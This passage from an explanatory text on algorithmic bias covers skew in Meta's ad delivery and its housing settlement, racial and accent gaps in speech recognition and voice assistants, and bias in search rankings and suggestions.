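Facebook reported the gender of the people an ad reached, but not their race. To estimate race, Ali and colleagues used public voter records from North Carolina, which include each voter's race. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. About 10% of deliveries went outside these areas and could not be classified.

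Content had a much larger effect than budget. The audience for a bodybuilding advertisement was over 75% men on average, and the audience for a cosmetics advertisement was over 90% women. Most of the difference came from the picture. Swapping the pictures while the advertisements were running reversed the gender balance within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

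This suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically and not just reacting to users. To check, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image data. When the researchers aimed these pictures at all American users, the stereotypically masculine ones still reached a larger share of men than the feminine ones, with results close to those for the visible versions (roughly 60% and 45% men). Users could not have caused this difference by reacting to the pictures, because they could not see them.

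The researchers then advertised real listings for 11 kinds of job and several kinds of housing. These are some of the results:

| Advertisement | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry jobs | Over 90% men, over 70% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Janitor jobs | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Taxi driver jobs | 75% Black |
| Luxury homes to rent | 27% white |
| Cheap houses for sale | 49% white |

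The evidence that the platform favoured a group comes from comparing advertisements that had the same chance to reach the same people. An uneven split between groups is not enough on its own, because some groups use Facebook more and the uploaded records may match more of one group's accounts. A neutral advertisement that ran beside the housing ones also went mostly to Black users.

Ali and colleagues call these differences "skew" and do not claim that they are always wrong. In another test, the audience was 80% white for an advertisement for country music albums and 13% white for one for hip-hop, which many people would call good matching. Skew in job and housing advertisements does allocative harm, because some groups are shown fewer of these opportunities. The results cover only the advertisements tested, which the researchers had set to win as many clicks as possible, so they do not show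 how large the skew is for job advertisements in general.

Later audits found similar patterns. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes a Princeton study in which Meta showed advertisements for public colleges disproportionately to white users and advertisements for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users, despite neutral targeting. The campaign group Global Witness advertised real jobs with gender-neutral words and pictures and found that Meta showed the mechanic advertisements mostly to men and the teaching advertisements mostly to women. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), a lawyer for the complainants says the group got similar results in the Netherlands and France.

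Delivery also affects companies that are only testing which of two advertisements works better. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that Meta's prediction algorithms, as well as the advertiser's targeting, influence who sees an advertisement. Two versions can therefore reach different people, and one may get more clicks only because its audience was more receptive.

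### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the United States sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in advertisements for it. The complaint covered the delivery of housing advertisements as well as their targeting. The parties settled at once. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Meta had to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, stop using its tool for finding similar users in housing advertising, and build a system to reduce disparities in delivery.

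Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. It compares an advertisement's actual audience with its eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen any advertisement on Meta. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of all the advertisements that the eligible audience recently saw, and $d_g$ is its share of the showings of this one, then

$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

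If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but men get 40% of the showings, the variance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$, so a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares. (This is not the "variance" of statistics.) The main targets in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* were to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements by sex and 81.0% by estimated race.

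The system measures the audience at intervals and applies a multiplier to the bid, raising or lowering it to bring the shares closer together. In the auction example, a multiplier of 1.06 for the second group would be enough. The part that chooses the multiplier uses the latest group totals and a numerical summary of the viewer, but does not receive the viewer's race or gender. It therefore relies on proxies, which also contribute to the bias it is meant to correct.

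Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the system on for one advertisement in each pair and off for the other. They turned it on by labelling advertisements for things like golf and hair products as housing advertisements. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. However, the researchers did not know the true eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that used the system. This made those advertisements likely to look close to the target, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears.

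Their findings on cost do not depend on that estimate. Advertisements run with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. This can happen because the variance formula compares only shares. The formula also counts showings rather than people, so showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

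In tests, dividing a $20 ad budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women usually reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. Most advertisers could not do this because they do not know the race of their audience, but Meta could do it for them using its estimates of race.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) described plans to extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues found that the system had little effect in those categories. The hair product advertisement reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system, 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and 43–44% when they labelled it as housing. They tested only one product this way, but the result suggests that Meta applied a looser standard where it had no legal target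 to meet.

An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, used figures supplied by Meta to check the company's compliance with the housing targets. The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies after that date, but the numerical targets came from the settlement.

In July 2025 a court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss a suit against Meta over college advertisements, according to the plaintiff's lawyers at the Washington Lawyers' Committee (*ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*). Anadolu Ajansı reported that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in 2025 that Meta's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by sex, though it did not find discrimination by age. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. France's equality watchdog also found unlawful discrimination in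 late 2025 and gave the company three months to fix it.

### The data or the algorithm?

People who blame the data argue that an optimisation procedure can only use differences between men and women that its examples contain. If both groups in the auction example clicked equally often and rivals valued them equally, the same auction would treat them alike. Correcting the data can also work without any change to the algorithm. Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical heart-attack model improved once it had records of more women.

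The case for blaming the algorithm is that its design can change the outcome even when the data stay the same. The same users wait an extra 0, 0.1 or 0.5 seconds depending on the loss function and the weights. Given the same photos, a system labels either two thirds or all of the hidden cooks as women, depending on how it picks an answer. In the auction, the predictions are already correct, so perfect data would not help the second group. The auction's rule turned a gap of 0.2 percentage points into complete exclusion, so users' behaviour alone does not explain the result.

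Both arguments are right about what they show, because changing either the data or the algorithm can change the outcome. They conflict only if the bias must have a single cause. The dispute persists partly because it affects who is responsible. Facebook argued in court that advertisers were wholly responsible for where and when their advertisements appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the transparent pictures. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who has brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica after the 2022 settlement that removing algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility.

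Some repairs cost money, because showing an advertisement to people it would otherwise miss can mean outbidding a rival. Under Meta's system the advertiser pays the difference, so its advertisement is shown fewer times for the same budget. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta should bear part of the cost. They also propose letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit advertisements. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) similarly recommends asking people which of these advertisements they want to see. Neither of these user choices would stop an advertiser with a low budget from losing the auctions for people whom other advertisers value more.

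## Speech recognition and voice assistants

When a voice assistant gets a request wrong, the user usually knows at once but cannot tell whether other people have the same trouble. Researchers can find out by running recordings of speakers from different groups through the same system and comparing the error rates.

### From sound to action

A microphone samples air pressure thousands of times a second. The recogniser cuts the samples into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. In the traditional design, an acoustic model then estimates which speech sounds each slice might contain, and a language model estimates which words are likely to come next. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "the dog jumped over the", after which a language model might give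 "fence" a probability of 5%.

A decoder then searches for the sequence of words that best fits both kinds of evidence. If $A$ is the sound and $W$ is a possible sequence of words, it looks for the $W$ that maximises

$$P(A \mid W) \times P(W),$$

where the acoustic model supplies the first factor and the language model the second. Suppose someone says "he a pastor", leaving out "is" as AAE grammar allows. The sound might fit those words five times better than "he's a pastor", while the language model makes the mainstream wording 20 times as likely. The product then favours "he's a pastor" by 4 to 1, and the recogniser changes what the speaker said.

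Many newer systems merge these parts. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compares a traditional system with two newer designs. The first, wav2vec 2.0, converts sound directly to letters, often without a separate language model. The second, OpenAI's Whisper, is a single network that writes the transcript piece by piece, using both the sound and the text it has already produced. Whisper still learns which words usually follow which, so its transcripts can also shift towards familiar wording.

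A voice assistant adds several steps before and after speech recognition. A small program listens for a wake phrase such as "Alexa", and the device then records until the user seems to have finished. Another program usually identifies the requested action and its details from the transcript, such as setting a timer for 30 seconds. The assistant then carries out the action and answers in a synthetic voice. A request for a timer can therefore fail because the device misses the wake phrase, stops recording during a pause, or gets one word wrong.

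### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the recogniser replaced, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number actually spoken. If someone says "set a timer for thirty seconds" and the recogniser outputs "set timer for thirteen seconds please", it has dropped "a", replaced "thirty" and added "please", so the WER is 3/6, or 0.5. The WER can exceed 1 if the recogniser adds enough words.

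Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight. In the request "set a timer for thirty minutes," dropping "a" does no harm, while replacing "thirty" with another number sets the timer for the wrong time, but each error adds one sixth to the score. Two groups with the same WER could therefore have very different success with a voice assistant.

A recogniser's score also depends on the spelling in the human transcript it is compared with. Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask" in their human transcripts because no recogniser spells the word the way some speakers of African American English pronounce it. Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often wrote "tes" when a speaker left the last consonant off "test". This counts as an error because their transcripts use standard spelling, even though "tes" matches what the speaker said.

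### The 2020 study of five companies

Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They cut the interviews into short clips and matched the two groups by age, gender and clip length, which left 2,141 clips per group and a total of 19.8 hours of speech. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best (0.27 and 0.15) and Apple's did worst (0.45 and 0.23), but every system made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers.

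The averages understate how often the systems failed badly. If a WER above 0.5 makes a transcript useless, the systems failed on 23% of the clips from Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. Black men had the highest WER, at 0.41, followed by Black women at 0.30, white men at 0.21 and white women at 0.17.

To see whether dialect explained the gap, a linguist counted AAE features in 150 of the clips and divided each clip's count by its number of words. The sentence "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has five such features in 13 words, for a density of 0.38. Clips with denser AAE tended to have more errors. Speakers from Rochester, New York, used the fewest AAE features, and their median WER of 0.20 was close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento.

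The researchers then asked which part of the recogniser was failing. Missing vocabulary could not explain the gap, because each system's vocabulary covered 98 to 99% of the words both groups said. They had no access to the companies' language models, so they tested three public ones using perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers were easier to predict, partly because they used fewer different words. AAE grammar was still harder for the model to predict, with a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor".

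For the most direct test, the researchers found 206 pairs of short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said word for word. The words were identical, so only the sound could make the difference:

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
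| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the fault lay mainly in the acoustic models, probably because companies had trained them on too little speech from Black people. Their test compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white people, so it supports the claim that pronunciation and rhythm are enough to produce a large gap. It is weaker evidence that grammar doesn't matter, because phrases that both groups used are unlikely to contain much African American English grammar.

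The Stanford study tested transcription services rather than Siri or Alexa themselves. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, the team used four companies' paid services and built an iOS app to reach Apple's free one. The companies do not disclose whether their assistants run the same versions. Requests to an assistant are also shorter and more predictable than an interview about someone's life, so the gap for assistants could be larger or smaller. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, by Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon Alexa AI, describes a way to find groups of speakers who get worse results and then improve recognition for them.

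### Dialect or recording quality?

The white speakers in the 2020 study lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and their recordings came from two separate research projects. If one project had worse microphones or noisier rooms, the effect on accuracy would look like a racial gap. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) call this "confounding by provenance" in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*.

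The objection has some merit. Koenecke and colleagues defended their result partly by pointing out that errors rise with the density of African American English (AAE). But Princeville, North Carolina, had both the densest AAE and the oldest recordings, which interviewers made on cassette tape in 2004. The old tape could account for part of the pattern.

The comparison between Washington, D.C., and Rochester avoids this problem because interviewers recorded digitally in both cities in 2016. Speakers in Washington used AAE features almost twice as often as those in Rochester (0.088 per word against 0.047), and their median WER was higher (0.31 against 0.20). Only 13 of the speakers came from Rochester, and the recording rooms may have differed, but the result is what we would expect if dialect matters. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* attributes the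 disparity to both dialect and recording quality.

A better design is to record all speakers in the same way. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of recordings from Washington State. The speakers had four different ethnic backgrounds but came from the same region, and they all read words in the sentence "write ___ today". The table gives the word error rate (WER) for each group, including speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people.

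| Speakers | Amazon | Google | Apple | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 16% | 14% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 26% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 23% | 24% | 23% | 21% |
| Chicano | 13% | 21% | 24% | 35% | 23% |

The gap in error rates between African American and white speakers remains, but it is smaller than in the 2020 study and varies a lot between companies. IBM's system made no more errors for African American speakers than for white ones. The tests date from 2022 and cover only four speakers per group, so one unusual voice could shift a group's average by several points. The speakers also read words from a list, which hides most of a dialect and probably makes the gap smaller than it would be in conversation.

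Medical recordings also show a racial gap like the one in the 2020 study. *Decoding disparities* compared four systems on conversations between nurses and patients at home. According to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, Amazon's general transcription service had a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Some of these errors were unrelated to dialect, because the scoring also penalised correct words that a system had assigned to the wrong speaker. A racial gap exists despite the objection about recordings, but its size in the 2020 study is less certain because nobody knows how much of the 16 points came from the recordings.

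### Have newer systems closed the gap?

Speech recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap between accents is closing as companies train larger models on more speech. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including versions of Whisper and Google's Chirp 3, on eight datasets of accented English that the systems' developers had not used for testing. For each dataset, they calculated the gap by subtracting the word error rate (WER) for mainstream American or southern British English from the WER for the accent with the highest average.

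The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank reliably over time on only two of the eight datasets. On the one covering accents of the British Isles, the gap widened again with the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period. On the other, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points.

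When a later model recognized speech less accurately than an earlier one, the setback was also larger on average for less common accents than for mainstream English. This was true in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically reliable in six. On one set of short sentences, the word error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS, a later model built to cover over a thousand languages.

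These results do not prove that the gap has stopped shrinking. Sixteen systems is a small sample for detecting a trend, and the eight datasets come from only four collections. Using the accent with the worst results in each dataset also makes the gap look larger than it is for most accents. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, so the study provides little evidence about AAE. But if making models larger were enough to close the gap, it should have clearly narrowed on more than two datasets.

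Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Across the technical reports for these systems, they counted 61 evaluations on English test sets, and only 12 used a test set designed to cover a range of accents. Mainstream American English was always included, often as both read and spontaneous speech. FLEURS, a multilingual test set, was meant to use "native" speakers of each language, and its English is mainstream American.

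A single average can hide the problem even when the test set includes many accents. Suppose 95% of the words in a test come from mainstream speakers, with a WER of 5%, and the rest come from speakers with another accent, with a WER of 30%. The average is 6.25%. If a new version lowers the mainstream WER to 4% but raises the other to 40%, the average falls to 5.8%, and the developers report an improvement. Meta evaluated MMS in roughly this way, with one average over all of Mozilla's Common Voice collection.

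Accent disparities in speech recognition may have causes beyond pronunciation. In *Performance Disparities between Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues audited popular English services using recordings of speakers from around the world. Accuracy was related to how closely the speaker's country of birth aligned politically with the United States, even after they controlled for several linguistic factors. Speech recognisers don't use information about political alignment, so the most likely explanation is that alignment correlates with another factor, such as whose speech companies collect.

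### Which dialect features cause errors

To fix a recogniser, developers need to know which features of a dialect confuse it. Mojarad and Tang studied two features of African American English (AAE) by running 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 African American speakers through five freely available systems. One is the reduction of final consonants, as when "test" becomes "tes'", which also occurs in other kinds of English. The other is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy".

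Leaving out "is" or "are" was associated with a word error rate (WER) 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher, depending on the system. Reduced consonants made every system less likely to transcribe the affected word exactly right, but they raised the WER of the whole utterance by at most 3.2 points, and for four of the five systems this increase disappeared in stricter analyses. When both features occurred together, their effects roughly added up, with no sign that either feature amplified the other's effect.

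This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that the problem lay mainly in the acoustic model. Both results could be true if pronunciation causes frequent small problems and grammar causes rarer but larger ones. Reduced consonants are very common in AAE, while missing forms of "be" are less common. Language models also learn from text that contains little AAE, so they would assign its grammar a low probability.

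Grammar has a large effect partly because of how word error rate (WER) is calculated. If a recogniser turns "she happy" into "she is happy", it has added one word to a two-word utterance, which gives a WER of 0.5. A voice assistant would probably respond to both versions in the same way, but a court transcript should record what the witness said. The systems were also worse at transcribing other words in the same utterance, so added words explain only part of the effect.

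The result for reduced consonants is less certain. Two people who checked a sample by ear agreed only 60% of the time on whether a consonant was missing (a kappa of 0.18), and the software that labelled the rest did no better. Mislabelling would tend to hide a real effect. Utterances that leave out "is" probably also contain other features of African American English, which may cause some of the errors.

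Mojarad and Tang found that the larger version of wav2vec 2.0 lowered the overall word error rate from 47.9% to 42.1%, but did not shrink the increase in errors when speakers left out "is" or "are". The systems they tested were older or smaller than the best available, and included only the smallest version of Whisper, so the finding may not hold for current products. Further training on African American English can help. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), it cut the disparity by 38.9% in relative terms.

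Scott and colleagues studied vowels and other sounds, and argue that two vowel patterns, one of which is keeping "caught" distinct from "cot", drive the errors for African American speakers. Their counts give this little support. Of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on the African American speakers, only 10 coincided with either pattern.

### When the transcript is right

Errors in a transcript can affect whatever a company uses it for. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates how well tutors talk to their students. The software rated the Black tutors higher than the white tutors when it used human transcripts, but that advantage disappeared with machine transcripts because the speech recogniser made more errors on the Black tutors' speech. Retraining the recogniser on Black speech reduced the problem but did not remove it.

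In the older design, a perfect transcript would solve much of the problem, because the program that chooses the answer receives only text. Two people who say the same words in different accents would get the same transcript and so the same treatment, though dialect words and grammar would still show.

Newer assistants can use models that respond to audio directly, without a separate transcript. These models receive the speaker's words along with their accent and clues to their age and gender, all of which can affect the answer. Researchers at the University of Washington reported in 2026 that models which transcribed accented speech well still scored it lower. Measuring only the word error rate would not have revealed this problem.

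*VIBE* (2026) tested such models on open-ended tasks and measured how much their answers varied with the speaker's accent. The pattern held on a second set of recordings with different accents and sentences. Accent made the most difference when the model gave advice (a score of 8.25) and the least when it reviewed job candidates (1.97). The models most affected on one set also tended to be most affected on the other (a correlation of 0.76), although the second set had only 24 speakers.

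Users may not notice the bias. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared models' answers to people with six accents and found the models about equally polite to all of them, with 88% of the comparisons ending in a tie. The answers differed in helpfulness. LFM2-Audio scored 0.59 points higher for southern British speakers than for eastern Europeans, while the gap between accents for Qwen3-Omni was only 0.14. But when a language model picked the best and worst answers from a group, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream American English.

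*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), by contrast, tested nine models and found them relatively robust to demographic factors. Changing the language or the order of the answer options affected their answers much more. A model that picks from a list has less room to treat people differently than one that gives advice in its own words, which may explain part of the disagreement between studies. The evidence so far supports testing these models with the same words in different voices, but does not establish that most are biased against most accents.

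### What errors do to users

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), a team that included researchers at Google, asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* reports that 28 had changed the way they spoke in order to be understood, and that 23 felt frustrated by errors. One participant said Siri had called the wrong person. Another said the technology was made for "the standard middle-aged white American".

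The researchers chose only people who had already experienced errors and believed their way of speaking was the cause, so these numbers do not apply to African American users in general. The diaries are better evidence of what the experience is like than of how common it is.

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed a broader group of 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson, including Black, Caribbean Hispanic and Native American speakers. Most felt that the technology ignored their cultural background and that they constantly had to adjust to it. Many blamed themselves for the errors even though they recognised that the systems weren't designed for them. Participants were still willing to help improve the technology. All participants used voice technology regularly, so the survey missed anyone who had given up on it.

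If people change how they speak to an assistant, the company's records will understate how poorly it recognizes their usual speech. A user who slows down and avoids dialect may get a low error rate, but only by making an effort that other customers don't have to make.

Wenzel and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same errors affect Black and white users differently. They recruited 54 Black and 54 white users and told them they were testing a new voice assistant over Zoom, but a researcher was playing scripted replies. Half of the participants, chosen at random, got 5 wrong replies out of 14, and the other half got 1. For example, the assistant started a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30, or played "Hello" by Adele instead of the song by Lionel Richie.

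Black participants who got many errors were more self-conscious, in a worse mood and lower in self-esteem than those who got few. They also rated the assistant lower (4.46 on average, compared with 5.30). White participants' ratings did not differ significantly (5.06 with many errors and 4.77 with few). Wenzel interprets the errors as microaggressions, everyday slights that need not be intentional. On this view, an error hurts more when it resembles a familiar experience, such as a white person asking a Black speaker to repeat something.

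The script was the same for everyone, so differences in error rates between racial groups cannot explain the result. But each combination of race and error rate had only about 27 people, and participants took the survey right after the session, so the effect may have been temporary. The assistant also spoke in the voice of a white American woman, and the experiment does not show whether participants would have reacted the same way to another voice. If the finding holds up, the same mistake would harm some users more than others, even if error rates were equal.

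### Speech disabilities

Voice control is especially useful to people who cannot easily use their hands, but some of the conditions that limit movement, such as cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease, also affect speech. Dysarthria, which results from weak or poorly coordinated speech muscles, can blur the differences between sounds that the acoustic model relies on. People who stutter may repeat a sound, which the recogniser can transcribe as extra words, or pause for so long that the device stops recording.

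*Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* concludes from earlier studies that general-purpose recognisers need adaptation before they work reliably for people with atypical speech. Dysarthria varies so much from person to person that a model trained on other people with the same diagnosis may still fail. Some products therefore let users train the recogniser on their own voice. This works around the problem but requires the most effort from people who may find speaking tiring.

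Systems like Whisper add a different risk because they can produce text that matches nothing in the recording. In 2024, Koenecke and four colleagues reported that Whisper's transcripts sometimes included whole invented phrases, more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Long pauses seemed to contribute. An invented phrase can be worse than a garbled one because it reads like something the person might have said.

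### The voice that answers

Assistants can also do representational harm through their own voices. Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant all launched in the United States with female voices by default. In 2019 UNESCO published *I'd Blush If I Could*, a report named after Siri's former reply to a sexist insult. It argued that a female voice that obeys every command and responds meekly to abuse reinforces the idea that women should be helpful and submissive. It recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default.

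Companies had defended using female voices by saying that customers preferred them. This defence is weak if the preference comes from gender stereotypes, and female voices were never universal, since Siri launched in Britain with a male one. Psychologists have found that people apply social habits to machines even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In one experiment that Wenzel cites, people rated a computer tutor with a male voice as more competent than one with a female voice.

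That experiment shows people applying stereotypes to a machine. UNESCO's argument also depends on the reverse effect, in which using the machine changes how people treat women, and there is much less evidence for that. One can still object to the default female voice on the grounds that a company should not present obedience as feminine to millions of customers, whether or not it changes how they treat women.

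In 2021 Apple stopped preselecting a female voice for Siri in English and began asking new users to choose. A year later it added an American voice that does not sound clearly male or female. Amazon gave Alexa a male-sounding alternative in 2021 but kept the original voice as the default. Google labels its voices by colour instead of gender. OpenAI let users choose from five voices when it gave ChatGPT speech in 2023.

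Asking users to choose a voice removes the company's default, but most people may still pick a woman's voice, which would do little to satisfy critics concerned with the overall pattern. Giving every assistant a male voice would not obviously be better, since it could suggest that men are the ones who know the answers. A voice that does not sound clearly male or female avoids both problems, although listeners may assign it a gender anyway.

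## Search results, suggestions and images

A search engine gives a ranked list rather than the single answer a voice assistant usually gives. Users tend to start at the top and rarely get far down, so the order affects what they learn. They cannot easily find out what the engine ranked low or left out.

### How a search engine chooses results

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web, and the engine stores what they find in an index. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described how Google does this in a ruling on how to remedy the company's illegal monopoly in search. Google extracts about a trillion links, then removes duplicates, which leaves about 100 billion to process for possible indexing.

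As someone types, a search engine suggests ways to finish the query. It then retrieves pages that might answer the query. Older methods looked for pages that contained the same words, while a newer Google model, RankEmbed, compares meanings and can find a good page that lacks some of the words. The engine then ranks the pages by combining many signals. One of them, PageRank, rates a page by how many links lead to it and how important the linking pages are.

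Google uses data on users' past behaviour at all of these stages. It logs each query with the user's language, location and device, the results it showed, and what the user clicked, hovered over or quickly left. A system called Navboost tabulates 13 months of clicks and queries from users worldwide, as much data as Microsoft's search engine, Bing, receives in 17 years. RankEmbed learns from search logs and from scores that human raters give to results.

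When only a small community asks a question, a search engine has few clicks to learn from. The court, which was concerned with competition, described how small search engines struggle with rare queries because they see so few of them. Large engines have a milder form of the same problem. Models that compare meanings, such as RankEmbed, reduce it. RankEmbed needed a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, and a Google executive testified that it particularly helped with rare queries.

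### Why clicks mislead

Suppose two pages answer a query equally well, but one is at the top of the results and the other several places down. Users click the top one in 30% of searches and the lower one in 10%. A ranker that measures relevance by clicks will rate the top page three times as high and keep it there. More searches will not correct this, because the ratio stays the same.

The remedy is to separate seeing a result from choosing it:

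$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{seen}).$$

*To Model or to Intervene* (2019) calls the first factor the result's propensity. If users look at the top result in 90% of searches and at the lower one in 30%, dividing the clicks by these propensities makes the two pages equal again:

| | Top result | Lower result |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in 1,000 searches | 300 | 100 |
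| Chance that a user looks at it | 90% | 30% |
| Clicks divided by that chance | 333 | 333 |

Thorsten Joachims and colleagues corrected for the position of search results when training a ranking model in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016). They gave a click more weight if the result appeared where few people look.

However, a search engine records clicks but not where people look. It could swap the two pages at random in half of all searches. Each page would then get clicks in 20% of searches on average, and comparing the same page's clicks in both places would show how much position matters. But swapping gives some users worse results, so researchers have also tried to estimate the effect of position from ordinary logs. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) suggests that these estimates can be wrong because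 real logs also contain invalid clicks, deliberate attacks and the effects of how a result looks on the page. It instead used fixed weights derived from the share of clicks at each rank, which rose from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth. These weights are a compromise, since lower results also get fewer clicks because they are less relevant.

Reweighting clicks can't help a page that nobody sees, because it has no clicks. It also removes only the effect of position. If users see pictures of male and female doctors equally often but prefer the male ones, the corrected clicks will accurately reflect that preference.

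### Sweeney's advertisements and Noble's critique

Clicks may explain one of the first well-known cases of racial bias in search. For the 2013 study of criminal-record advertisements, Latanya Sweeney searched for more than 2,000 real people's names on Google's own site and on the Reuters site, which also carried Google's advertisements. Advertisements hinting at an arrest appeared whether or not the advertiser had an arrest record for that name. On the Reuters site, a name given mostly to Black babies was 25% more likely to bring up such an advertisement than one given mostly to white babies.

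The advertiser told Sweeney that it had supplied the same wording for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. Google's system tested different versions of an advertisement and favoured those that got more clicks. If users clicked on advertisements containing "arrested?" more often beside Black-sounding names, the system would have shown them more often beside such names, without anyone intending it. Sweeney could not inspect the system, so this explanation remained a hypothesis.

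A few years before publishing her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*, Safiya Noble found that a Google search for "black girls" returned pornography near the top of the results, although nothing in the query was sexual. In the book, she argued that people treat a search engine like a public library although it is an advertising business, and that its rankings present minorities the way the majority and paying customers see them. She argued that small repairs are not enough, and that the public needs oversight of search engines and non-commercial alternatives.

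Google had some control over the results for that query, and later changed them. Which pages existed and which ones people linked to and clicked on also affected the results, but Google decides how much those things count. The 2025 ruling gives some support both to explanations based on users' behaviour and to those based on Google's choices. It describes user data as a vital input to Google's search, but also notes that most of the signals Google uses to judge a page's quality come from sources other than user behaviour. Noble chose her example searches because their results were troubling, so they show that such results occurred, but not how common they were.

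### Suggestions

Suggestions depend on past behaviour even more directly than rankings do. According to Google, its suggestions reflect real searches, starting with common and trending queries that match what the user has typed. Google adjusts them for language and location and, according to its help page, also uses the user's own past searches. Choosing a suggestion is easier than typing, so suggesting a popular search can help keep it popular.

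In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google because its search suggestions completed her name with defamatory terms. Haak and Schaer (2022) write in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* that news reports about the case led even more people to search for and click on those suggestions.

Google uses automated filters to block suggestions that seem violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and employees remove others that break its rules. Since 2016 it has had a policy on suggestions about named people, because users might form an opinion of someone from the suggestions alone. The company acknowledges that this policy blocks some harmless suggestions. Users can still type whatever they like, and these rules do not affect the search results.

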